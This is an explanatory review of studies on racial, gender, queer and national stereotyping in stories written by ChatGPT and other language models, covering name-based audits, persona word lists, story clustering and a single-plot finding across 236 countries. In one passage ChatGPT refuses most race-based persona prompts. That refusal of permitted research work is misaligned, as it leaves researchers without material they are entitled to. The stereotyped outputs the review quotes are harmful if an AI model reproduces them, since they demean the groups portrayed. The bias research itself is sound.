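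The two ways of counting can also give opposite results. By the ordinary ratio, Asian women did well in the school stories, with a median of 0.45 across the models. But when only distinctive names count, ChatGPT 4 put Asian women in the weaker role 172.6 times as often as in the stronger one. This is probably because the ordinary ratio counts a small fraction of every Sarah as Asian, and Sarah usually has the stronger role.

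### Women, couples and the two versions of ChatGPT

Feminine characters were slightly more common than women are in the population, with a representation ratio of 1.07. Girls were generally the star rather than the struggling student in every school subject, including mathematics. White girls did best, with a subordination ratio of 0.25, so their share of the stars was four times their share of the struggling students. At work, women mostly had the weaker role. These results don't carry over to all fiction, since Finkley and colleagues' more recent animal stories had hardly any feminine characters.

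Non-binary characters had a representation ratio of 0.10. Couples other than a man and a woman appeared in fewer than 3% of the romantic stories. Among these couples, those of two women had the highest median ratio, at 0.28, and those of two non-binary people had the lowest, at 0.04. The eight neutral scenarios about romantic partners produced 40,000 stories across the five models, so chance can't explain the shortage. The shortage fits Gillespie's count from earlier that year, although his prompts were quite different.

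When Shieh and colleagues searched for words such as "gay" and "transgender", they mostly found stories about people who had lost their homes after coming out. In one of Claude's, a social worker called Elizabeth finds a foster home for a girl whose parents have thrown her out. The story never mentions Elizabeth's sexuality, so only the girl has a marked identity. Such stories were very rare. Among those about work, two came from neutral prompts. Ten had the gay or transgender person in the weaker role, and none had them in the stronger one.

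In all 32 stories about money in which a character called Alex is non-binary, Alex depends on a partner. Among straight couples in similar stories, the man had the stronger role in 66.4% of 14,282 cases. This contrast rests on one name in a small set of stories. In the domain as a whole, the non-binary Alex had the stronger role 24 times and the weaker one 46 times.

ChatGPT's two versions differed more on gender than on race. ChatGPT 3.5's classroom stories had the lowest White share of any model in any domain, at 71.0%. In the same stories, 3.9% of its characters were non-binary, compared with less than 0.5% for every other model. Some of these characters may be students whose gender the story left open, since the method counts every "they" as non-binary. ChatGPT 4 was the only model whose students in the neutral stories were more often masculine. It and PaLM 2 were the only models that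 did not usually give White women the stronger role in relationships. ChatGPT 4's White share was also at least 71.0% in every domain, so the paid version offered little more racial variety than the free one.

### Foreigners and their helpers

The counts don't explain why Maria struggles, so Shieh and colleagues also closely read stories with the most common distinctive names. One story, by Claude 2.0, was written for a prompt that required a struggling student in a foreign language class. John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and struggles to read and write Spanish, even though it is her first language.

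In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who struggles with both English and engineering and credits his eventual success to his mentor, Charlie. In a PaLM 2 story, Priya is a new Indian employee who is grateful to John for helping her adjust to American work culture. The researchers call this the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, because characters with such names always seem to have just arrived in the country.

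The researchers also find a "white savior" stereotype, in which a white character's goodness is the point of a story about somebody else's difficulties. The stereotype fits Claude's story about Jamal, an unemployed father of three, and Sara, the social worker who finds food for his family. Jamal is there mainly to be amazed by her persistence, and she gets the last line. It fits Charlie less well, because by the study's own estimate his name is only about 31% White. The researchers seem to have read Charlie as white because he is the helper, which assumes part of what they were trying to show.

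Names are least useful for identifying Indigenous characters. For every name in the stories, at most about 10% of people with that name are American Indian or Alaska Native. Many Native Americans have names that are also common among white people, but Shieh and colleagues treat the low percentages as omission. They found a Native American character called Dale in a ChatGPT 4 story by searching for the words "Native American". Fractional counting would have missed him. Dale teaches a friend to make dreamcatchers, and 18 of the 19 stories with a Native American in the stronger role were similarly about traditional hobbies. In 12 of 13 stories with an Inuit character, that character was a sick patient. These searches are better evidence about Indigenous characters than the name data, although they only find characters whose identity the story mentions.

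### The word "American"

In the printed power-laden prompts, the stronger character comes first and is the only one called American. A person who hears about "an American doctor" and "a patient in need" may assume that the patient is foreign, because otherwise there is little reason to mention the doctor's nationality. A model trained on ordinary English could easily reproduce this pattern. The missing "American" label, rather than the character's weakness, may therefore explain some of the Juans in the weaker role.

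The neutral relationship stories also need two characters, but Juan appears only 4 times in them, compared with 965 times in the weaker role and 115 times in the stronger one. The need for a second name therefore can't explain why he appears so much more often in those roles. The missing "American" label still might, since the neutral date prompt calls both partners American. Settling this would require prompts that call neither character American or put the struggling student first.

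Two members of the team later studied nationality in the same 500,000 stories. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) searched for characters whom the text links to a country other than the United States. It found 8,919 power-laden stories in which the weaker character had such a link and 145 in which the stronger one did. Italy accounted for 42% of the countries linked to stronger characters, and nearly all the stronger characters linked to Italy were teaching someone to cook Italian food. No stronger character was linked to an African country.

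They then grouped countries by the roles that their characters played.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of the group's characters |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | new employee whom an American software developer mentors | 59.3% |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | patient of an American doctor | 57.5% |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | patient of an American nurse | 50.5% |
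| France, Germany, Japan, Brazil and ten others | friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% |
| Mexico, China, South Korea and four others | struggling student in a foreign language class | 17.7% |

The grouping used only the characters' roles, not the text of the stories, yet the third group consists of four countries where American forces have fought or been stationed in large numbers. Foreign characters were not always helpless. Those from richer countries had more varied roles and were usually friends or partners.

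These results could still reflect the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reran the 50 power-laden prompts with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, replacing "American" with each of 195 countries, as in "a star student from Iran". They generated 30 stories per prompt, which made 1,500 for each country and 292,500 in all. If models favour whichever country the user mentions, a star student from Iran should also mentor struggling foreigners.

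Only 172 of the new stories linked a character to a different country from the one in the prompt, and that character was always in the weaker role. The United States accounted for 21 of these stories, or 1.4% of its total, and the Netherlands came second with 6. The average for all countries other than the United States was about 0.05%, so American prompts produced foreign characters in the weaker role roughly 27 times as often. Since the model and the wording were the same for every country, this is good evidence that the pattern is specific to American settings and does not depend on the word "American".

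The rerun is less convincing about changes over time. The rate fell by more than half, from 3.6% of the 250,000 older power-laden stories to 1.4%, but Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference. They compare the 1.4% with 1.8%, which they got by dividing by all 500,000 older stories, half of which had no weaker role. The rerun changed both the model and the prompt wording, so the drop could mean that the newer model is less biased or that "from the United States" suggests a foreign patient less strongly than "American" does.

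It also counted countries rather than names, so a struggling student called Maria with no stated origin would not appear in its results. The original finding about names therefore remains untested on this newer model.

### Census figures and hundred-word stories

The neutral prompts are not entirely neutral. The one for science class specifies a student who "excels", so it measures who is portrayed as a good student rather than who is in the class. This may be why Sarah and Maria each appear about as often in the neutral stories as in the star role. A census of the whole population is also an odd baseline for a classroom, because American schoolchildren are less white than American adults. Comparing the stories with schoolchildren alone would make the shortage of minority students look worse.

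The Florida data have the opposite effect, because White people make up 63.87% of those voters, compared with 59.3% of the national population. A model that used names in the same proportions as Florida's voters would therefore get a representation ratio of 1.08 for White characters, with no bias of its own. This accounts for part, but not most, of the amount by which the observed ratios of 1.25 to 1.34 exceed 1. Shieh and colleagues considered a dataset of mortgage applicants instead, but 82.33% of the people in it were White.

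Census comparisons are even less suitable for nationality. Nguyen and colleagues compare the 14.3% of Americans who were born abroad with a figure of 1.8%, which is a share of only those neutral stories that mention another country. As a share of all neutral stories, it is below 0.1%. Neither figure shows how many immigrants are missing, because a short story about a doctor's night shift has no particular reason to mention where the doctor was born.

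The subordination ratio avoids most of these problems because it compares a model's stronger characters with its weaker ones. It requires no census data, and an error in the estimated race of a name affects both groups of characters. Real differences in school results could justify a ratio somewhat above 1, but nowhere near 184.

The 100-word limit probably makes the stories more stereotyped. A writer has only a sentence or two to establish a struggling student, and "had just moved from Mexico" does this quickly. In a longer story, Maria might turn out to be good at chemistry or help John in return. The audit therefore shows which stock characters the models use when they have to be brief, and its ratios may not apply to a novel or a long role-play. The researchers note that creative writing made up 21% of conversations in one analysis of chatbot use, but those conversations can be much longer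 than these stories.

Their argument that the stories harm readers relies on psychological research into stereotype threat, and they did not test it on readers.

### Newer models

All five models are now several generations old. The closest thing to a successor is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 recent models. The stories were about 200 words long, and each prompt named one attribute of the protagonist, such as a low income or a non-binary gender, and left the rest to the model. Because the prompts specify part of the protagonist's identity, the study can show what else a model adds to a non-binary character, but not how often it would write one unprompted.

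Le Jeune and colleagues looked for pairs of attributes that appeared together at least twice as often as they would by chance. They found 1,580, and 247 people in Britain rated about half of them for harmfulness. Based on the raters' median scores, 118 pairs reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced at least 20 of these.

Some of the associations resemble those in the stories of 2023. All 23 models associated non-binary protagonists with the arts and creative industries, and in one of the older stories, by Llama 2, Alex pursues photography while their girlfriend pays the bills. Fourteen models associated people from South or Central America, a region in which the study includes Mexico, with a basic education 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. This figure concerns a protagonist's schooling, so it can't be compared directly with Juan's 184 to 1, which concerns who gets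 which of two roles. But the association between Latin America and low achievement outlasted the models of 2023.

Other defaults vary even between models from the same company. About 60% of the protagonists in GPT-5.4's stories were women, while about 60% of those in GPT-5 Mini's were men. Anyone describing ChatGPT's gender default therefore needs to name the model that wrote the stories.

### A hundred successful Spaniards

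The audit's prompts were all in English and about Americans. A much smaller study tested ChatGPT-4 on characters from Spain. Gabino-Campos, Baile and Padilla-Martínez (2025), in *Social Biases in AI-Generated Creative Texts*, asked the paid version for 100 made-up stories of 150 words each about successful Spanish people. They then asked it to state every protagonist's gender, age, sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status, consistent with the story.

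ChatGPT described 51 protagonists as male and 49 as female. One was bisexual, and the rest were heterosexual. All were Hispanic and between 28 and 45 years old, with an average age of 35. Their body mass indexes ranged from 20.8 to 24.1, all within the normal range.

The second request made ChatGPT state details that a story would normally leave out. One protagonist, Diego Pérez, is a runner from Zaragoza who wins Olympic gold and sets up a foundation for young athletes. Nothing in his story concerns his love life or his faith, but ChatGPT listed him as heterosexual and a non-practising Catholic. Asking for these details is a direct way to find defaults that don't appear in the text. The answers are weaker evidence about what readers encounter, because someone who sees only the story can imagine Diego as gay.

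The gender balance may also depend on the method. Gabino-Campos and colleagues requested all 100 stories together, so ChatGPT could alternate between male and female protagonists. A person who asks for one story might get a male protagonist much more than half the time. For the same reason, the 100 stories are not independent tests. Even if they were, one bisexual character would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

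The result for ethnicity is harder to interpret because "Hispanic" is mainly an American category and covers both a white Spaniard and a Peruvian immigrant in Madrid. The label therefore does not show that all hundred protagonists were white, and one of them, a musician from Granada called Raúl Sánchez, has dark skin. It does suggest that none came from, say, a Moroccan or Chinese family, which is a clear omission in a country with many immigrants.

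The word "successful" probably explains some of the other results, such as the characters' wealth and the lack of teenagers. It less obviously explains why no characters are over 45. Gabino-Campos and colleagues attribute the narrow range of characters to unrepresentative training data, but they examined only the stories and ChatGPT's descriptions of them. The narrow range could equally result from later training.

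## Stories that name a Black or a queer character

Open-ended prompts produce few stories about minority characters, but researchers can get more with identity prompts, which specify who the character is. For example, they can ask for a story about a Black woman and compare it with one about a white woman. ChatGPT's second description of Alex, written after the user said she was Black, gave a hint of what such comparisons find. But that was only one pair of texts, and comparing hundreds requires a method for identifying the differences.

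### Words that set a group apart

Cheng and colleagues developed such a method, and later researchers borrowed from it. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for personas, short descriptions of an imagined person, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders and collected 90 personas per combination from each model, for a total of 2,700. They then searched for words that distinguish each marked group from an unmarked one, using white people and men as the unmarked groups.

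Suppose "resilience" appears 40 times in the personas of Black people and 10 times in an equally long set about white people. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. The standard error of that logarithm is roughly the square root of 1/40 + 1/10, or 0.35. Dividing 1.39 by 0.35 gives a z-score of about 3.9. Counts of 4 and 1 have the same ratio, but their z-score is only 1.2, because a difference between such small counts could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z-score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The full calculation also adjusts each count using the word's frequency in the other personas, which stops very rare words from getting extreme scores.

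For a combination such as Black women, a word must pass two comparisons, one against all white personas and one against all men. This test is loose enough that "her" passes for Black women, since a third of the white personas describe men.

The lists of distinguishing words included "blue", "fair" and "blonde" for White personas, and "strength", "community" and "resilience" for Black ones. They included "headscarf" and "religious" for Middle Eastern personas, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women, and "identity", "norms" and "expectations" for non-binary people. The lists need interpretation because some entries are accidents of grammar. For example, "an" distinguishes Asian personas, presumably because it precedes "Asian".

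A search for hostile language would find hardly any of this. On an automated scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering words can still do harm when applied to a whole group, and they cite research linking the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress. Replacing a stereotype with its opposite doesn't help much. In GPT-3.5's lists, "independent" appeared only for women and "leader" only for Black people. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect a remark to be relevant, so calling only the women independent suggests that independence in a woman is worth remarking on.

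White and Black Americans had answered the same prompt for an earlier study, which provided a human baseline. Measured against a published list of stereotypical traits, the models' personas were more stereotyped than the people's. But the models used only the list's flattering words, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used these supposedly Black traits even more often for white people. This is a good reason to compare the personas' words directly instead of relying on a predefined list. The researcher must still decide in advance which group is unmarked, so this comparison cannot discover a model's default.

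Finally, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the personas differed in more than their labels. They deleted pronouns and explicit references to race, ethnicity and gender, then trained a classifier to identify the group from the remaining words. It was right about 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5, so the personas did differ beyond their labels. But the personas are largely about looks, and words like "almond-shaped" or "coily" reveal a person's race without describing their life.

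Stories are a better test of that, but the evidence from them is thinner. Cheng and colleagues collected 30 stories for each of the 15 combinations. In one of the printed examples, a white man called Jack, who is "ordinary" but has a dream, saves up and travels the world, facing troubles he chose to take on. In another, a Black executive assistant called Delilah Washington works through her colleagues' prejudice to win a promotion that usually goes to white men.

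According to Cheng and colleagues, words such as "determined" and "worked hard" define the stories about marked groups, especially women of colour. Their full word lists support this for Latino characters, but not for Black women. Apart from "her", "she" and "black", the only word that passes the test for Black women is the name Sheila. The test may have missed others because there were so few stories.

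ChatGPT appears only in an appendix because it often refused, replying that describing people by race promotes stereotyping. Four of the six persona prompts produced apparent refusals between 67% and 100% of the time. The other two, which told ChatGPT to convey the identity without stating it, produced none. That instruction is close to asking for a stereotype, as Cheng and colleagues concede about one of them. ChatGPT's responses to these two prompts included "golf", "camping", "finance" and "marketing" for white people, and "racism", "discrimination" and "resilience" for Black people. These words show what ChatGPT associated with each group, but they probably exaggerate the stereotyping a user would have seen after simply asking for a Black character.

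### Ancestors and new beginnings

Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025) compared whole stories in *Yet another algorithmic bias*. They became interested after testing ChatGPT on a school writing exercise, a story about a bank robbery. The story did not describe the robbers' looks, so they asked ChatGPT for a description. It gave the three men dark or tanned skin and made the woman light-skinned so that her appearance would "contrast with criminal activity".

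For the study itself, the researchers used one prompt, "Write a short story about a Black/white woman", in Portuguese and English. They collected 82 stories in 2023 and 2024, 48 of them in Portuguese. ChatGPT wrote 38, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Sabiá, a Brazilian model, wrote 30, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote 14. The researchers count seven models, treating GPT-4o with Canvas, its editing window, as a separate model.

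One analyst read every story, extracted passages that seemed to express its main themes, and compared them across models and languages. Colleagues from linguistics and computer science then reviewed the interpretation. They found that stories about Black women repeatedly dealt with ancestry, resilience and inspiring others, while those about white women dealt with self-discovery, new beginnings and belonging.

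Two of GPT-4o's English stories involve a grandmother. In one, Eleanor, who is white, leaves a library in the snow with a letter about a love her grandmother kept hidden. In the other, Amara, who is Black, remembers her grandmother telling her that "our roots go deep", and then takes on the duty of speaking for the generations before and after her. In other stories, Llama's Emily leaves her office job to study art, and GPT-4o's Eliza finds a new beginning in a small town by the sea. ChatGPT titled one of the conversations "Black Woman Inspires Hope".

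In a story by Sabiá-2, white attackers stone a Black woman called Ana, "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right". Bonil and colleagues wanted a word such as "supposedly" before "racial superiority", but few readers would take the idea as the narrator's own opinion, because the sentence attributes it to the attackers, whom the story has just called arrogant and prejudiced. The more convincing complaint is that Ana's story, like so many of the others, is about racism at all.

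In a result specific to ChatGPT, GPT-4o often set stories about Black women in Africa, particularly in Nigeria or on the coast, and gave the women African names when the prompt was in English. It made the connection to Africa much less explicitly in Portuguese. An English-speaking user in London or Atlanta who asks for a story about a Black woman may therefore get one about a seamstress in Lagos. Although this setting is not Western, it suggests that the model treats Black women as being from elsewhere.

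The researchers also asked the models to check the stories for bias and rewrite any that were biased. GPT-4o flagged a breeze "from the Atlantic" because readers who don't know that coast might feel left out, and "dusty roads" because the phrase might insult villages. It missed the themes the researchers had found, and the models' rewrites mostly paraphrased the originals or deleted details.

The study's weakness is its lack of counts. Ancestry appears in "almost all" the stories about Black women and strength in "most", but a reader can't tell how many of ChatGPT's 38 stories fit the pattern, or how many of the white women also had an inspiring grandmother.

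The models seem to have treated "Black" as a theme and "white" as a detail of appearance. An innocent explanation for the focus on race is that a person who types "Black woman" rather than "woman" presumably has a reason, and a human writer might well conclude that the story should be about race. But by the same logic, "white woman" should produce stories about being white, and it rarely did. The closest printed case is Sabiá's Clara, who reflects that everybody has their own history and beauty whatever their skin colour.

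Prompts that convey race through a name avoid the problem, since a name does not make race the topic. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of four models, used Black African names and found a similar contrast in a South African context. The Black characters mostly lived in or near townships, and the stories defined them by what they had to overcome but defined white characters by where their lives were heading.

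### Three clusters and a classifier

In a follow-up, *Clustering Discourses* (2025), Bonil, Gondim and colleagues tested whether the contrast would hold in a much larger sample. They generated 2,100 stories in Portuguese, half about Black women and half about white women. They used Llama 3.2-3B, a small model by Meta, so none of the results concern ChatGPT. Half of the prompts also specified a name, drawn from the most popular names in 105 countries, and each name appeared equally often with each race. In that half, at least, any difference between the two sets of stories must come from the word for race, not the names.

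A second program converted each story into 1,024 numbers, so that stories with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then searched for dense groups, without labels showing which woman each story was about. It found three groups and left the stories that fitted none of them unassigned.

| Group | Black women | White women | Typical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social overcoming | 98% | 2% | A teacher, doctor or community leader overcomes racism or poverty |
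| Ancestral myth | 100% | 0% | A queen, healer or warrior saves her people with supernatural powers |
| Self-discovery | 2% | 98% | A woman with a stable life feels that something is missing and finds it, often in art |
| Remainder | 53% | 47% | Not examined |

The descriptions come from close reading of 18 stories, six per cluster. From each cluster, the researchers chose the three stories closest on average to the rest and the three furthest away. This is sensible, because a description that fits the outermost stories probably fits the ones in between. In one of the myths, a sorceress called the Black Queen raises storms to drive off an invading army. In a story of self-discovery, Sophia has a good career and a quiet life but longs to see what lies beyond her town.

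Unfortunately, they did not read any of the remainder, where a story about a Black woman with a dull job and a romantic problem would most likely be. The percentages don't show how large the remainder was, so we can't tell from them what share of all the stories followed the three scripts.

Before clustering, Bonil and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the 1,024 numbers whether a story was about a Black or a white woman. The classifiers averaged 94.89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best reached 100%. The researchers conclude that the numbers represent the stories well and that the two kinds of story are easy to tell apart.

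The researchers report no step that removed racial terms from the stories, and "Black woman" was among the prominent terms in the stories about Black women. A program that only looked for *negra* and *branca*, the Portuguese for "Black" and "white", could score close to 100% even if every plot were identical, so the accuracy does not establish that the plots differ.

The clusters are better evidence, because the word *negra* can't have separated the realistic stories about Black women from the myths when the prompts for both contained it. The algorithm must have responded to something else, and the 18 stories suggest that it was genre and plot. The racial terms may still have helped to separate the white women's stories from the other two groups. Deleting those terms and rerunning the analysis would show how much they contributed. Another test would be to replace *negra* with *branca* in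 the finished stories, since a classifier that relied on plot would classify them as before.

The choice of model also matters, because weak models may produce stock plots more often than strong ones do. Llama 3.2-3B is much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT and makes mistakes in Portuguese, such as writing that the Black Queen can make it "rain or dry". Still, the realistic and self-discovery clusters closely match what the earlier study found in a mixed set that included GPT-4o, though the queens and sorceresses may be peculiar to Llama.

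### Queer tenants, patients and friends

Neither Brazilian study collected stories about "a woman" of no stated race, so neither can show whether the story told about a white woman is also the default story about a woman. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) made a similar comparison for queer identities, using three groups: queer people ("gay man", "trans woman"), people the prompt described as not queer ("cis man"), and people with no stated sexuality or gender history ("man", "person").

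The texts are role-played conversations and letters rather than fiction. The model plays or talks to a tenant, patient, employee or friend, or writes a letter of recommendation for a student. In one example, when a friend asks about holiday plans, the cis man played by Google's Gemma 3 mentions a small gathering at his ageing parents' house, while the gay man it plays complains that an aunt asked at Christmas whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

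The researchers tested four models whose weights are public: Gemma, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. None of them is ChatGPT, though OpenAI also makes ChatGPT. Each model produced 18,600 texts for each of the five settings. The researchers then ran three tests.

The first tested whether a classifier using only word counts could identify the group after the researchers had deleted all identity terms. They expected its recall, the share of a group's texts it labelled correctly, to be higher for queer people than for either of the other groups, and it was in nearly every case. The table shows the results for OpenAI's model.

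| Setting | Queer | Explicitly not queer | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 85% | 38% | 33% |
| Medical | 82% | 57% | 30% |
| Everyday conversation | 79% | 48% | 34% |
| Letter of recommendation | 87% | 38% | 40% |
| Work | 86% | 46% | 42% |

The gaps were often much smaller for other models. In Gemma's medical conversations, for example, the three figures were 84%, 82% and 75%. The pattern had two exceptions. Llama's explicitly non-queer patients were slightly easier to identify than its queer ones, and Qwen's letters were easiest to identify when the student's identity was unspecified.

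Recall alone can mislead, because a classifier that always answered "queer" would score 100% for queer texts and 0% for all others without detecting anything. The figures for OpenAI's model look a little like this, with recall for the unspecified group close to the one in three expected from random guessing. Precision, the share of "queer" labels that were correct, would show whether the classifier was merely overusing the label. Some of the words it relied on fit the hypothesis, such as "pronouns", "discrimination" and "inclusivity" for queer people. Others, such as "kwargs" and "chatcompletion" for unspecified people, are fragments of computer code.

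The second test compared topics. A program sorted the texts for each setting into topics, and the researchers calculated how far apart two groups' topics were. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each group's distribution, P and Q, with the average of the two, M:

*divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)*

The sums run over all topics. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the groups have no topic in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of queer tenants' conversations are about rent and 40% about discrimination, while 90% of other tenants' conversations are about rent and 10% about discrimination. The divergence would be about 0.09.

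Queer texts differed significantly from those of both other groups for every model and setting, but with thousands of texts per group, even a small difference is statistically significant. The scores are also not comparable across models or settings, because each has its own topics. The topics themselves are more informative. Queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or transition, and other patients about a broader range of complaints. Trans people know this from real clinics as "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a doctor asks about the gender of a patient who came about something else. In letters of recommendation, the three groups shared many topics.

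For the third test, three human raters per text, all of them LGBTQ+ themselves, judged whether the person in it was queer. The identity terms were again missing. The researchers had three hypotheses:

- some of the texts contain a signal of identity;
- the texts are a mixture, in which some contain a signal and others leave the raters guessing;
- raters usually interpret the signal correctly.

All three held for the queer texts. By the researchers' statistical model, about 38% of Gemma's queer texts and about 74% of Llama's contained a recognisable signal, and raters read those signals correctly at least 99% of the time. These are the most useful effect sizes in the study, and they mean that most of Gemma's queer characters sounded like anybody else. The results for people who were not queer are less stable because they depend on how the researchers counted the answer "undecided".

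A signal isn't necessarily a problem, though. The classifier associated "partner" with queer people in several settings, but a tenant who mentions a partner has revealed very little and has not been reduced to being queer. A man who says that he and his boyfriend are going skiing for Christmas would be just as recognisably gay as the man with the tactless aunt, but his holiday would not revolve around being gay.

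Ghosal and colleagues anticipate the objection that such conversations are realistic. They accept that queer people face more discrimination at work, and that a model might reasonably mention this when the topic is discrimination, but they argue that it should not do so when the setting is neutral. But some of their settings are not quite neutral. In one prompt, the character talks to an HR manager about "an issue" in the workplace. If all we know about a person is that she is trans and has gone to HR, discrimination is a fairly obvious guess. The question about holiday plans is a fairer test.

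### Warmth, competence and being misunderstood

The Stereotype Content Model, from social psychology, describes stereotypes of a group by warmth and competence. Earlier research connects low scores on both with contempt, neglect and harassment, which makes the framework appealing for linking portrayals with harm. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 is the model family behind the original ChatGPT, but they used it through the developers' interface rather than ChatGPT.

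The researchers first asked 97 people how society sees seven groups: women, men, non-binary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Participants rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence, and chose the most negative terms for non-binary people. GPT-3.5 ranked the groups similarly but scored them all more favourably. When asked for words to describe the groups, participants most often gave "normal" for heterosexual people and "confused" for non-binary people, while GPT-3.5 gave "traditional" and "inclusive".

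Ostrow and Lopez then collected 50 generated texts per group, with prompts such as "Tell me a story about a lesbian character." A program extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives and counted those related to warmth or competence. The pattern was weaker than in the survey. The competence ranking was still roughly recognisable, but texts about most groups contained more words related to warmth than to competence.

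Ostrow and Lopez found a clearer difference by reading the stories. In one, a man learns to rock climb and becomes stronger and more confident. In others, a non-binary character feels misunderstood and attracts whispers, a lesbian faces lifelong discrimination, and villagers condemn a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. Ostrow and Lopez write that all three models frequently used words about struggle when writing about these three groups.

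Their published lists of the five most distinctive words per group support this less well for GPT-3.5. Its words for non-binary people were "individual", "character", "community", "friends" and "beacon". Its words for lesbians included "mountains" and "kindness", and its first word for men was "dragon". "Challenges", one of the examples of struggle, comes from Llama's list. With so few texts, one story can put a word on a list, so these differences between models may not mean much.

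Bonil and colleagues cite stronger evidence on newer OpenAI models from Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long, who had models write college application essays. The essays for trans and non-binary applicants tended to centre on suffering and trauma. The more advanced o1 wrote richer and more emotionally complex essays than GPT-3.5.

Warmth and competence are probably the wrong scales for this problem because, like the sentiment scores for Cheng's personas, they measure whether a portrayal is flattering. An outcast who bravely wins over the village scores well on both. "Brave" and "resilient" even count as signs of competence, although Ostrow and Lopez note that they allude to discrimination. A character can be admirable in every story while only ever enduring hardship.

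### Different stories or fewer stories

In these studies, identifying a character as Black or queer tends to change what the story is about. Most of the researchers also call these stories narrow, arguing that minority characters get one kind of story while everybody else gets the full range of human experience. The evidence that the stories are narrower is weaker than the evidence that they are different.

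Nearly all the tests compare one group with another, so they can show that two groups get different stories but not that one group's stories are narrower, which depends on the variety within each group. In the invented example of the tenants, the queer tenants' conversations are more varied, because they are split 60 to 40 between two topics while the other tenants' are nearly all about rent. Divergence can be high whichever group has the wider range. Ghosal and colleagues could check for narrowness by measuring how evenly each group's texts are spread across the topics they already have.

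Bonil and colleagues conclude that white women get a broader range of experiences, but their own algorithm found two clusters of stories about Black women and only one about white women. The stories about the white women Emily, Eliza and Sophia aren't especially varied either. Between them, they leave an office, a city and a quiet town for a more fulfilling life. Language models repeat themselves whoever the story is about, but the cliché in these stories doesn't depend on the characters being white.

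This still disadvantages the other characters. Bonil and colleagues say they object to Black women getting only stories of resistance, not to such stories themselves. If ChatGPT refused to write about named groups, which Cheng and colleagues recommend considering for personas, it would avoid the stereotypes but leave those groups out again. More praise would not help, because the stories already contain plenty.

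Users can try to avoid the problem by specifying a plot as well as an identity, for instance by asking for a story about a Black woman who suspects that her neighbour is stealing her post. None of these studies tested whether this works. The romances in Lai's study suggest that it may only partly work, because GPT-5 and the other models wrote different scripts for different couples even when the prompts were otherwise the same.

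## One plot for 236 countries

Specifying a character's nationality may change a generated story much less than making the character Black or queer, which tends to change what the story is about. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that ChatGPT has used, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in total. The scenery varied by country, but the plot was mostly the same.

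### The festival that saves the town

The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with only the nationality changed. It included "potential" because, without it, the model often summarised existing novels. When Rettberg and Wigers later tried the prompt without the word, the model usually wrote the stories in the country's own language.

In a typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city. A childhood friend or elderly neighbour tells her that the town is in trouble. She organises a community event, the town rediscovers its heritage, and she decides to stay. Stories for other countries follow the same plot with a different problem and setting.

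| Stories for | The trouble | The solution | Local detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | People are leaving, or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings | A festival, a community garden or a reopened train station | Trains, harvest festivals |
| Norway | A forest spirit warns that people and nature are out of balance | The heroine organises the village or comes to terms with herself | Fjords, pines |
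| Ghana (one story) | Young people care more about smartphones than traditions | A festival and lessons in traditional dance | Village elders, dances |
| Israel | Neighbours dislike a friendship between a Jew and an Arab | A festival, a shared artwork or stories about family heritage | Olive trees |
| Palestine | Soldiers or unnamed injustices threaten the village | Murals, vigils and tree planting | Olive trees |

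There are exceptions. In some of the Indian stories, the protagonist wants to leave the village to get an education, although in many of these she comes back.

The stories contain almost 20 million words, about as many as 200 novels, and Rettberg and Wigers didn't read them all. They had GPT-4o mini identify each protagonist and summarise each story in 50 words, and they used software to count words and classify emotions. To compare the plots, though, Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled those from many other countries, and marked the Norwegian plot points by hand. After about ten stories per country, the same content kept recurring.

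The paper therefore gives no figure for how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot. The claim is well supported for the four countries whose stories Rettberg read closely, but less so for the other 232. Researchers could produce a count by checking each existing summary for a return home, a threatened community and a festival.

The paper gives figures for titles and words. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines", and 41 have a title about whispers, secrets or echoes. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", including 14 called "The Last Train Home". "Heart" is the most common word overall. Even in the quarter of countries whose stories use it least, it appears about five to seven times per story. American stories have no spirits, and they have small towns where most others have villages.

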